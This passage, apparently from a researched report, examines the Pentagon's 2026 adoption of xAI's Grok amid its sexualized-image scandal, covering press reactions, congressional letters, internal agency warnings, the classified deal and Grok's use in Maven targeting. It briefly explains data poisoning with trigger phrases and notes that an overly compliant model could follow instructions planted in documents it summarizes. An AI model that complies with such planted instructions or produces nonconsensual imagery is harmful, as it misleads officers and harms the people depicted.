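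The sexualized images would hardly count under Hegseth's criteria. A user who asked for a picture of a woman in a bikini got one, so Grok would pass a test of truthful answers. Many of the pictures were illegal, but the legal part of Hegseth's definition covers "the activities of the department", which do not include those of X users. He could have treated the images as evidence of how xAI manages its products, but his criteria did not require it.

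Judged on accuracy and relevance, Grok would lose marks in Futurism's test for giving outdated home addresses and details of people the reporters had not asked about. The current addresses were accurate and would pass. xAI's usage policy forbade doxxing, but finding out where a suspected enemy lives is ordinary intelligence work. If that policy applied to the Pentagon, it would be the kind of limit on lawful military use that Hegseth had ordered the department to avoid.

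## How press, critics and supporters judged the timing

Hegseth's criteria barely covered what Grok had done to members of the public, but many journalists who reported on his speech mentioned it near the top of their stories. Most of them also presented the Pentagon's choice of Grok as new, although the agreement was three weeks old.

### What the first reports led with

Toropin and Klepper mentioned the "global outcry" in their headline and described the images in their third paragraph. They asked the Pentagon about Grok's problems and got no immediate answer. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026), published on the evening of the speech, opened with Hegseth's criticism of the defense industry and Musk's return to favor at the White House. It then noted that the plan for Grok was going ahead "despite a global backlash".

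The technology press was harsher. Gizmodo's *'Star Trek Real'* introduced Grok in its first sentence as a chatbot known for racist conspiracy theories, praise of Hitler and child sexual abuse material. eWeek's *'Not Woke'* mentioned the backlash in its headline. BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* (2026) called the project unsurprising but said the timing raised doubts about the government's commitment to AI safeguards.

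*Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), in the military trade publication Defense One, focused more on the strategy than on the chatbot. It pointed out that the memorandum never mentions the ethical use of AI. It also argued that the "any lawful use" clause conflicted with the Pentagon's long-stated preference for "meaningful human control" over weapons, which Hegseth had neither repeated nor withdrawn. Commanders might interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

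Two conservative outlets gave the images less attention. The Washington Examiner first mentioned them in its sixth paragraph and added that Gemini and ChatGPT had also produced sexualized images without a similar backlash. Blaze Media's *'Unleashing the warfighter'* (2026) did not mention them, perhaps partly because it covered Hegseth's whole day in Texas, where he also swore in Navy recruits and spoke at Lockheed Martin, and gave Grok one sentence. Two outlets are too few to show how the conservative press as a whole treated the story.

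Semafor's *Pentagon adds Musk's Grok to its AI arsenal* (2026) treated the announcement as an ordinary technology purchase. It mentioned only that Grok had "run into its fair share of problems".

### The December agreement that reporters left out

The Associated Press, the Washington Examiner, Blaze Media, Defense One, Gizmodo, BGR, Semafor and the progressive news site Common Dreams did not mention the 22 December 2025 agreement with xAI. BGR listed the July contracts and the December launch of Gemini, but not the xAI agreement that followed. Bloomberg Government, however, wrote that Hegseth had "confirmed" the plan, which implies that it already existed.

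The agreement was easy to find in earlier news coverage. Fox News had reported that the Pentagon would add Grok to GenAI.mil as soon as early 2026, and Townhall (2025) had quoted the press release. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, had explained that Grok would run at IL5 and be the portal's second model.

Hegseth was partly responsible for the mistake. According to Gizmodo's transcription, he told the audience that "today, we're excited to announce the next frontier AI model company" to join the portal. A reporter who heard that had no obvious reason to look for an earlier announcement.

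In January, while governments were condemning Grok, Hegseth reaffirmed the Pentagon's earlier choice of it and set a month for the launch. A reader of that month's reports could easily conclude that the Pentagon had only then picked Grok. Hegseth can still be criticized, but only for not pausing.

Several reports also went further than what Hegseth had promised. An Associated Press explainer in Newsday reported him as saying that Grok would soon be on "every unclassified and classified network". International Business Times' *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* reported that both Grok and Gemini would be on all of those networks that month. Hegseth had not named a company for the classified networks, though the Pentagon's press release did link Grok to work above IL5. Many critics then argued about secret data, although the January launch concerned a website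 for unclassified work.

### Public Citizen and J.B. Branch

The day after the speech, J.B. Branch of the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the choice of Grok for the Pentagon "a national security disgrace", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. Branch, who works on holding large technology companies to account, argued that a system unable to meet basic safety standards should not get access to classified data.

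Branch later wrote two essays on the subject. These and the Public Citizen statement are among the most detailed criticisms of the decision, but one author wrote all three, so they are not independent opinions.

In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, published by the national security site Lawfare on 18 February, Branch (2026) argued that the scandal had been foreseeable. He began with Musk's purchase of Twitter in late 2022, after which the company relied less on human moderators. He wrote that the risks became unmistakable in August 2024, when Grok's new image features produced violent and nonconsensual sexual pictures. In February 2025 Musk invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual).

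Branch then compared the government's conduct with its own rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, tells them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, to monitor it afterwards and to stop if they cannot reduce the risks. Branch saw no sign of a public pause or reassessment. In his clearest example, the Department of Energy was trying out Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which handles nuclear weapons safety, while the department's own inventory listed the required pre-use testing as still "in-progress".

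In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argued on legal grounds that an agency approves a system based on what it knows at the time and must reconsider if serious new evidence appears. He described suspending use in the meantime as routine risk management that presumes no wrongdoing. He expected defenders to reply that every language model has flaws and that singling out Grok was unfair, and he answered that the risks of other models do not excuse Grok's failure.

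Branch overstates parts of his case in the Lawfare essay. He describes all three million images in the CCDH's estimate as nonconsensual, although the CCDH had not checked for consent. He also writes that Hegseth had announced Grok for classified networks. The OMB's testing rules, as he describes them, apply to high-impact uses, and much of the office work on GenAI.mil probably is not high-impact. His main complaint still holds, because nobody in the government had publicly explained why Grok did not need a second look.

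Public Citizen had wanted Grok out of the government well before January. FedScoop reported that more than two dozen advocacy groups had urged the OMB to bar it, and a coalition letter from Public Citizen (2026) cites an earlier letter, from October 2025, about Grok's accuracy and bias. The deepfakes gave this existing campaign new evidence, but the campaigners would probably have opposed a launch in any month.

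Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, said in a PBS interview by Landers, Cuevas and Craig on 16 January that she wanted the Pentagon to "answer for" spending public money on Grok. She also thought that once Grok was running on military servers, an enemy might be able to exploit the faults behind the images, or others not yet found, though she did not claim to know of a fault that could be used this way.

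### The senators' letter of 9 February

Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth four weeks after the speech. Jon Ossoff of Georgia led the group, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon's use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). The others were Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Dick Durbin, John Hickenlooper and Raphael Warnock. They cited Grok's Holocaust denial and racist content as well as the sexual images from the January scandal.

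The U.S. Senate letter (2026) asked for answers by 2 March. Apart from a general question about the Pentagon's rules on AI, the senators wanted to know:

- whether the Pentagon had reviewed the earlier incidents before Hegseth's announcement, and whether it had made a full comparison of Grok with other AI platforms
- how it would keep Grok from producing antisemitic, racist or sexual content
- how it would protect service members' data, given Hegseth's order to open military data for "AI exploitation"
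- whether X or any other third party would have access to what staff typed into Grok, to its answers or to its logs
- what it would do about SpaceX, a defense contractor that had just acquired xAI and might gain access to the same material.

The first of these comes closest to addressing the timing, but the senators asked about a review before the announcement, not before the December agreement. The Pentagon could have reviewed the Hitler posts before signing the agreement, but the surge of images came afterwards. A full answer would have had to cover both the period before the agreement and the period before the announcement.

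The questions about access are hard to answer from public documents. The contract would determine whether xAI may keep logs and whether its staff may share them with colleagues at X or SpaceX, because the IL5 rules do not settle either question.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply. On 15 March, Senator Warren was still asking whether it had tested Grok, in a letter about its reported decision to let xAI into classified systems (Warren (2026)). In a letter of 6 July, she complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers" about its AI contracts (Warren (2026)). The earlier request she cited was her own, so the Pentagon may still have replied privately to Ossoff's group. xAI had been a little more forthcoming, telling lawmakers that an "unintended update" had caused the antisemitic posts, according to Jewish Insider.

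### Supporters' reasons

Hegseth and the officials around him argued mainly that the Pentagon had to move faster, and on that view another round of review is part of the problem. Hegseth said the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair" while possible adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", and he blamed a risk-averse culture for keeping good tools from the troops. In a press release about the trip, quoted by Blaze Media, the Pentagon accused its own bureaucracy of obstructing companies such as SpaceX and Lockheed Martin.

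Supporters also had an ideological reason to favor Grok. Hegseth promised that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" and said it was not building "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". Musk had sold Grok as the alternative to such chatbots, so its reputation for saying what others would not was part of its appeal to these supporters.

The practical case for Grok was its access to X. Gizmodo described photographs the White House released of officials monitoring the US operation in Venezuela on 3 January. The photographs show X on a screen behind Hegseth, with what looks like a search for "Venezuela". If commanders were already watching X during operations, a tool that could sort through the posts would clearly be useful.

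Semafor gave the most ordinary explanation. It argued that large organizations buy several models because a different one seems to pull ahead every few months, and that Hegseth was doing the same, whatever he said about ideology. When Grok finally reached the portal, the Pentagon's announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), mentioned modest uses such as market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management.

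These are reasons for adopting AI quickly, for having more than one model, or for preferring Grok. None explains why the Pentagon could not spend a few weeks checking Grok after the images came out. The Washington Examiner came closest to a defense on that point by remarking that other chatbots had made such images too.

### The argument from timing, step by step

Critics seldom set out their reasoning in full. It seems to run as follows:

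1. The images show that xAI's safety practice was weak.
2. The same weakness probably affects the version of Grok made for the government.
3. The Pentagon could have waited for a review at little cost.
4. So it should have reviewed Grok before setting a launch date.

There is good evidence of weak practice at xAI, but it points to two different faults. One is permissiveness: xAI introduced a "spicy mode", and Musk promoted both the edit button and provocative uses of Grok. A company that chooses to be lax with the public could still be strict for a military customer that demanded it. The other fault is poor control, which is more worrying for the Pentagon. X announced restrictions on 14 January, and reporters got around them within a day. The Hitler posts followed an update that xAI itself called unintended.

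Pfefferkorn partly excused xAI on the grounds that US law has no exemption for researchers who try to make a model produce illegal images, so a developer that tests for this risks prosecution. The excuse does not cover pictures of adult women in bikinis, and xAI's rivals work under the same law. Grok posted millions of its pictures as public replies on a social network, and the Examiner's comparison named no other chatbot that had done so.

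Defenders can reply that the military would get a separate product. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez's official account of the eventual launch, describes versions of Grok and ChatGPT added to GenAI.mil alongside a special version of Gemini. A separate version on an internal website has no anonymous users and does not reply to strangers' photos in public, so a repeat of the January scandal there was always unlikely.

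But Fox News had reported in December that the Pentagon would be using xAI's Grok family of models, so the military product would probably share much of its training with the public one. It could also share the public version's excessive compliance. After the Hitler posts, Musk admitted that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts", as Branch recalled in the second essay, and that also describes a chatbot that undresses a woman because a stranger asked. Officials at the GSA had privately warned of something similar, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. If an office used an overly compliant model to summarize documents or posts on X, the model might follow a false instruction that someone had planted in one of them, and an officer reading the summary might not notice.

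The GSA's 2025 test of Grok 4 is evidence on the other side because it examined the model's behavior, but it took place before the surge of images and could not cover later versions. The second premise is plausible, but nobody had publicly demonstrated it in January.

The deal came before the outcry, as defenders of the timing often point out, but a customer can usually delay using a product after signing for it. The press had also been reporting on Grok digitally undressing women since May 2025.

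The second reply is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held contracts with the same $200 million ceiling, so xAI did not get a larger award than its rivals, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Gemini was already running, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have provided the second model that supporters of diversification wanted. By 1 May, with Grok still not on the portal, the Pentagon was reporting that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to a press release quoted in Warren's July letter. Officials could not have known this in January, but they did know that Gemini was available to everyone.

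The argument is therefore a fairly strong case for a short review before launch, with some public account of the result. It supports a permanent ban much less, because that would need evidence about the military version itself.

### Whether an IL5 clearance answers the critics

Supporters can also point out that Grok had to be cleared for IL5 before anyone in the Pentagon could use it. This addresses some of the senators' concerns about data, but not their concerns about what Grok writes, because IL5 covers only data protection.

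The Pentagon itself has blurred the difference. When it added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, reporters asked about using ChatGPT for intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions on the use of force. According to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, an official did not address those uses and replied that the portal's tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at IL5.

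To test Grok's behavior, evaluators might give it questions with known answers, hide misleading instructions in documents, try to provoke posts like those of July 2025, and run the same tasks on Gemini for comparison. In her March letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any "Test and Evaluation", which she called typical of its other purchases. In July she asked how the Pentagon compared the accuracy of different companies' models. Public Citizen filed a records request for any completed reviews of Grok and any final findings on whether it complied with federal rules. A clearance for hosting can't replace the results of behavioral tests, though the Pentagon may have run such tests without announcing them.

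### The charge of favoritism toward Musk

Some critics thought the timing showed that the administration was protecting a political ally. Branch wrote in Lawfare of leniency for "well-connected firms". Common Dreams noted that Musk had spent a record $290 million supporting the president's 2024 campaign. International Business Times noted that Hegseth made the announcement at Musk's SpaceX, days after the company won a $739 million Space Force contract. BGR saw the State Department's threats against Britain as a further sign that the administration supported Musk.

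All this establishes a motive for favoritism and looks awkward. The best documentary evidence of favoritism concerns another agency, the GSA, whose staff were told that the White House wanted Grok back on sale. For the Pentagon, there is the former employee's account that xAI was added late to the July contracts. In September 2025, Warren reminded Hegseth in a letter, quoted by MeriTalk, of the duty to buy "through a competitive acquisition process".

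Other facts fit the charge less well. Google got onto the portal first, and xAI's contract had the same ceiling as its rivals'. The Space Force contract went to SpaceX, which did not own xAI at the time and, as eWeek pointed out, had also won military work under earlier administrations. No public document shows that Hegseth kept to the January date to benefit Musk. In March, Warren asked for all the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI about their agreement on classified systems. Similar records for the earlier deals would be the best evidence of whether Hegseth did so.

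### The charge of a signal to foreign regulators

Another complaint was that the announcement undercut governments trying to rein in X. The Associated Press noted in its explainer that US officials were endorsing the technology even as other governments condemned it. Branch argued in the second essay that when the US government keeps using a system under investigation, it implies that the risks are tolerable. He thought this would weaken American arguments for responsible AI abroad.

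There is little evidence that Hegseth meant to send such a signal. He mentioned neither the images nor the investigations. The visit was one stop on a month-long "Arsenal of Freedom Tour", so he is unlikely to have chosen the date because Ofcom would act that morning. The open threats to Britain came from the State Department and members of Congress, and concerned a possible ban on X, not the Pentagon's software.

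The announcement could still have had that effect unintentionally. But Ofcom continued its investigation, the European Commission opened its own two weeks later, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Branch treated the French search as evidence of how far Washington and its allies had diverged. It is also evidence that the Pentagon's endorsement did not deter those allies. The damage to American credibility is harder to assess, and Branch cited no allied official who had changed their view of US policy because of Grok.

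## What the Pentagon did with Grok from February to December 2026

Grok was not on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, by Hegseth's January deadline. The Pentagon moved faster on classified networks, where xAI had an agreement by late February and Grok later played some part in the war with Iran. Staff got access to Grok on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The two deployments had different clearances and purposes, so success or failure in one is weak evidence about the other.

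### The agreement on classified systems

On 23 February 2026 a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement allowing the military to use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) credited The New York Times with first reporting the deal. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on the networks where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose, the condition Hegseth had set for AI contracts in January.

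The Pentagon needed another model because it was about to break with Anthropic. As talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil began in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and called the measures "illegal and baseless", but left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers (U.S. District Court for the Northern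 District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September a second case, about a designation under another law, was still before a federal appeals court in Washington, and that designation remained in force (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

xAI's willingness to accept the clause was therefore a large part of what it had to offer. Axios found it unclear whether xAI could fully replace Anthropic or how long that would take, and defense officials admitted that removing Claude would be very difficult. The court's account also suggests that xAI had accepted similar terms earlier. The Pentagon was already demanding "all lawful uses" from Anthropic as a condition for joining GenAI.mil before it signed its own portal agreement with xAI in December.

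Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. The Pentagon does not appear to have described how it vetted xAI, which had announced its interest in classified work only in July 2025, seven months before the agreement.

### What changed when SpaceX bought xAI

SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in February, so Grok's maker now belonged to an established military contractor. In May the Pentagon listed SpaceX, not xAI, among its AI suppliers. In August it called the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", after the brand SpaceX uses for its government business. SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June, according to a photo caption in L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*.

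In a letter of 9 February, published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), six Democratic senators asked whether SpaceX might gain access to what service members typed into Grok. No public document answers this question, but the Anthropic ruling describes how the military ran Claude. According to the ruling, Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Its usage policy was only a contractual promise, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

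If the Pentagon runs Grok the same way, SpaceX would learn little from military users. That would ease concerns about data, but it would also make it hard for SpaceX to notice when Grok went wrong. On X, thousands of strangers saw Grok's posts about Hitler and its pictures of undressed women, and journalists reported on them within days. On a classified network, only the people using Grok can notice a fault, and they may not be allowed to discuss it publicly.

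### The warnings inside the government

On 27 February, four days after the agreement became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several federal agencies had raised concerns about xAI's tools. The warnings came before the Pentagon's decision, according to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026).

The oldest of these concerns came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications. It reviewed several language models in November 2024. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) cited people familiar with the review, who said the NSA had found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Claude. They said this had deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The version the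 NSA reviewed was more than a year old by the time of the February agreement. xAI may since have fixed the problems, but outsiders cannot check because the review is classified.

The CDAO had also turned Grok down while President Biden was in office. The Journal's sources gave several reasons:

- it was hard to trace the data xAI had used to train Grok
- Grok did not follow the federal government's standards for responsible AI
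- its safeguards were weak
- xAI had done too little "red teaming", in which a developer attacks its own system to find its faults.

The same office, the CDAO, awarded xAI a contract in July 2025, six months after Biden's term ended. It has not said publicly which of these objections xAI had dealt with by then.

A GSA team that studies AI sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. It found that they reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", not just unusual cases. This means Grok tends to go along with harmful requests when nothing around it screens them. The finding does not rule out safe use, since a customer can add its own filters, but the Pentagon would have to supply some of the protection itself. The GSA had approved Grok 4 for sale the previous September after its own tests. It still had not let federal employees try Grok on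 USAi, its site for testing different models, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal this was largely for safety reasons. Officials had recently been ordered to put xAI's logo on the site, although visitors could not use its models there.

Josh Gruenbaum, who had told GSA staff in August 2025 to put Grok back on the schedule, told the Journal that the agency had evaluated xAI's models rigorously and followed its established procedures.

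### Data poisoning

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that recent tests had shown it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", the corruption of data a model depends on. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. An attacker who plants enough false or slanted documents among that text may get the model to repeat the falsehood, or to behave in a particular way whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The user sees nothing unusual, because the false answer sounds as confident as any other.

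Grok is exposed to this risk because it draws on posts from X, which anyone can write. A closed military network would keep an enemy from feeding new posts to a copy of Grok already installed there, but it would not remove false material the model had absorbed during training. The Journal did not report how the testers measured the weakness or how much worse Grok was than its rivals, so the claim is hard to assess. However, it came from people who had examined Grok in a government setting, and an IL5 or Secret-level clearance is not designed to catch this fault.

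### The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI leaves

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had stepped down about two weeks before the Journal's report. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought in the department's push to expand AI. In memos sent up the chain of command, his team had described Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met the government's ethical standards.

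Johnson did not confirm this account. He referred the Journal to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and wrote that it had faced "impossible situations". *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reported that the memos had received little or no attention, while the Journal had reported only that they went up the chain.

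Nearly all of these accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have opposed the deal. But they describe similar worries at three agencies, and the GSA's finding about Grok's compliance matches Musk's admission that it could be too compliant. In the statement the Journal quoted, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell did not respond to the specific warnings and called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies".

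Some officials saw advantages in Grok. People familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal that Grok was good at imitating an enemy, which is useful in war games. A model that refuses few requests may well suit that job. But Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy and now advises a Washington think tank, doubted that Grok was as good as Claude at everything the military needed.

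### Warren's letter of March 2026

On 15 March Warren (2026) sent Hegseth ten questions about the classified agreement and asked for answers by 30 March. She wanted a copy of the agreement and the Pentagon's correspondence with the NSA and the GSA about Grok. She also asked what would keep Grok from leaking classified information, what would protect it from data poisoning, and whether the Pentagon had required fixes for the problems the two agencies and Johnson had identified.

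Another question was whether the Pentagon planned to put Grok into critical operational systems and, if so, how it would keep Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions". The United States had been at war with Iran for about two weeks by then.

Warren's evidence on leaks was weaker than the rest. She cited the Grok conversations that had appeared in Google search results in 2025, but users had chosen to share them through a badly designed button. The incident suggests that xAI was careless with data, though it does not show that Grok would disclose secrets from a closed network.

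No answer from the Pentagon has become public. On 6 July Warren wrote again about the Pentagon's AI contracts in general, and asked how the terms xAI had accepted in February differed from those it had since agreed with other companies. She probably would not have asked this if the Pentagon had sent her the xAI agreement. She wrote that the department had disclosed nothing about the substance of its classified contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use".

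### The agreements of 1 May

Those other contracts were part of a larger announcement on 1 May, when the Pentagon named seven companies that would put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to Warren's July letter, the agreements covered Impact Level 6, which includes Secret information, and Impact Level 7, which presumably refers to networks above Secret.

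The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the military had already deployed SpaceX's and OpenAI's tools for military scenarios and could now extend them to everyday operations. If so, the February agreement had led to the use of Grok within about two months.

Warren suspected that the Pentagon also wanted to pressure Anthropic, citing reports that officials hoped the new deals would make the company drop its objections to unrestricted use. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted eight suppliers so that it would not depend on one. The two aims are compatible, since a buyer with alternatives can more easily insist on its terms.

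### How Grok came into a pollution lawsuit

The Pentagon's most detailed public account of Grok in combat appeared in an environmental case in Mississippi. On 14 April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and MZX Tech over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, just south of Memphis. The turbines power two xAI data centers, Colossus I and II. The NAACP alleges the companies installed and ran them without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and to impose penalties of $124,426 per day of violation. The state's environmental agency had decided the turbines needed no permits.

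On 15 June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It attached a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Stanley as calling Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley described Grok as one of three models suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, and said the military's version had features that no other leading model offered.

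The lawyers wrote that Grok, through a system called Maven, had enabled US forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Stanley called this a sign of the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

### What Stanley's statement establishes

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, before Grok existed, to have software search drone video for possible threats, a job that had kept analysts at their screens for up to sixteen hours a day. It has since become the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. A language model is only one part of the system. Maven brings intelligence and targeting information together on one screen for more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley's (2026) *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee.

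News reports disagreed about whether Stanley had credited Grok or Maven with the strikes. In *Pentagon AI chief*, for The Hill, Fields (2026) wrote that Grok had "enabled" them. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* named Maven instead in the same sentence. L'Orient Today credited "Grok's Maven Smart Systems", although Maven does not belong to Grok and first ran on Claude. None of these reports quoted the subject of Stanley's sentence, and neither did the Justice Department's lawyers. The safest interpretation is that Maven sped up the strikes with Grok working inside it, and that Stanley thought Grok deserved some of the credit.

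Even on that reading, the statement establishes that by mid-June the military was using Grok in a system that helps choose and plan strikes, on networks far more sensitive than GenAI.mil. According to Air Force Times, Stanley listed Grok's uses in Maven as "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". A senior official made these claims under oath, so they carry more weight than a press release. They answer part of Warren's question from March, because a targeting system is a critical operational system, but Stanley did not describe the safeguards she had asked about.

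Fields quoted a longer list of functions, including planning, writing reports, predicting supply needs, managing personnel and medical supply lines, and analyzing the enemy's position by "red-teaming", which here seems to mean thinking through a situation as the enemy would. Most of this is staff work that supports a campaign but doesn't involve choosing whom to attack.

Stanley also said that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and Stanley put the total at about 1.5 billion words. Across all 50,000 of Maven's users, that would be 30,000 words each per day, more than most people could read carefully, so software was probably passing many documents through the models automatically. The figure covers all of Maven's users, so it may include text that other companies' models processed.

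### What remains unclear about Grok's part

Air Force Times noted that Stanley did not explain how military operators used Grok during combat missions. Grok might have summarized intelligence reports, suggested targets, ranked them, matched weapons to them or drafted the paperwork. A mistake in a summary that an analyst then checks is much less dangerous than a mistake in a list of targets that commanders approve in a hurry. Nobody outside the Pentagon can judge the risk without knowing which of these tasks Grok performed and who reviewed its work.

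The dates are uncertain too. Air Force Times placed the strikes in the first four days of fighting, but the quoted passages of Stanley's statement give a period of 96 hours without saying when it began. The war started at the end of February, days after the xAI agreement became public. If the 96 hours were the first of the war, the Pentagon had Grok working inside Maven very quickly. That is possible, since xAI may have started the work before the deal became public, and adding a model is easier than removing one. But *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran. Claude may therefore have done much of what Stanley later credited to Grok at the start of the war.

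A month earlier, in his testimony of 14 May, Stanley had credited Maven and the War Data Platform, another of his office's systems, with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. He did not mention Grok, but he named no other maker of language models either, so the testimony does not contradict his later statement. Still, he singled out Grok only when the government was defending a Grok data center, and the 2,000 targets were less than a sixth of the total he had given Congress.

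The numbers also measure only speed. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, but that average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular strike, because planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war and different teams would have worked at the same time. Stanley did not say how many targets Maven or Grok had identified wrongly, how many strikes missed or how many civilians died. He also did not compare the results with those of Maven running on Claude or without a language model, so the numbers do not show how much difference Grok made.

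### Why the government made the statement

The government had a reason to present Grok as important because it was trying to win a lawsuit. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, told Air Force Times that the case was not about national security and that the government was trying to protect wealthy companies from environmental law. The Justice Department also argued that the court should not review the government's reasons for seeking dismissal. If the judge agreed, neither the court nor the NAACP's lawyers could test Stanley's statements about Iran.

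The link between the turbines and the war was also less direct than the lawyers implied. They wrote that the NAACP was trying to "cut off the power that supports Grok". But the Pentagon's rules for Secret information require dedicated machines in a closed environment, so the copy of Grok inside Maven presumably did not run on the same computers as the public chatbot. Stanley's own argument was that without the turbines, xAI would have less capacity to train new versions, and the military's version would fall behind. That is a reasonable concern about the future, but not a threat to operations already under way.

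The dispute also mattered financially to SpaceX. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company disclosed plans to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment, according to Gizmodo.

### The military's classified work moves off Claude

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved from Claude to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had changed over "months ago". This fits Stanley's account of Grok in Maven in June, but Michael did not give a date either.

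Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He did not claim that Grok was more accurate, and he gave no test results. He also had reason to describe the change as a success, because he was defending a decision that a federal judge had just ruled against.

Michael made a better argument for having several models. He said it had been a mistake to rely on only one, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. The same argument applies to Grok, because the Pentagon could now switch to another model more easily than in February if Grok's faults proved serious.

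### The long wait for Grok on GenAI.mil

Officials kept promising the other models for the portal, but the dates slipped:

| Date | Statement or event |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon aims to deploy Grok in "early 2026" |
| 12 January 2026 | Hegseth promises Grok "later this month" |
| 27 February | Parnell expects Grok on the portal "in the very near future" |
| 16 June | OpenAI expects ChatGPT there in "early July" |
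| 31 August | The Pentagon launches Grok and ChatGPT |

Axios reported in February that Grok was already available in the military's unclassified systems. Those systems cannot have included GenAI.mil, because Parnell was still looking forward to Grok's launch there four days later.

The Pentagon does not appear to have given a reason for Grok's seven-month delay. ChatGPT joined the portal "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Grok needed the same clearance and arrived on the same day, so it may have gone through similar tests. ChatGPT also missed the target reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). A common cause, such as the clearance process or the portal itself, therefore seems more likely than a problem with Grok alone.

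The scandal over Grok's images is a poor explanation for the seven-month delay. In February, while investigations were open in Britain, California and the EU, the Pentagon was giving Grok access to classified systems and publicly praising xAI. It is unlikely to have done that if it was holding Grok back because of the images. Officials may still have used part of the seven months to examine how Grok behaved, as critics had wanted, but the Pentagon has not claimed that they did.

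### The launch of 31 August

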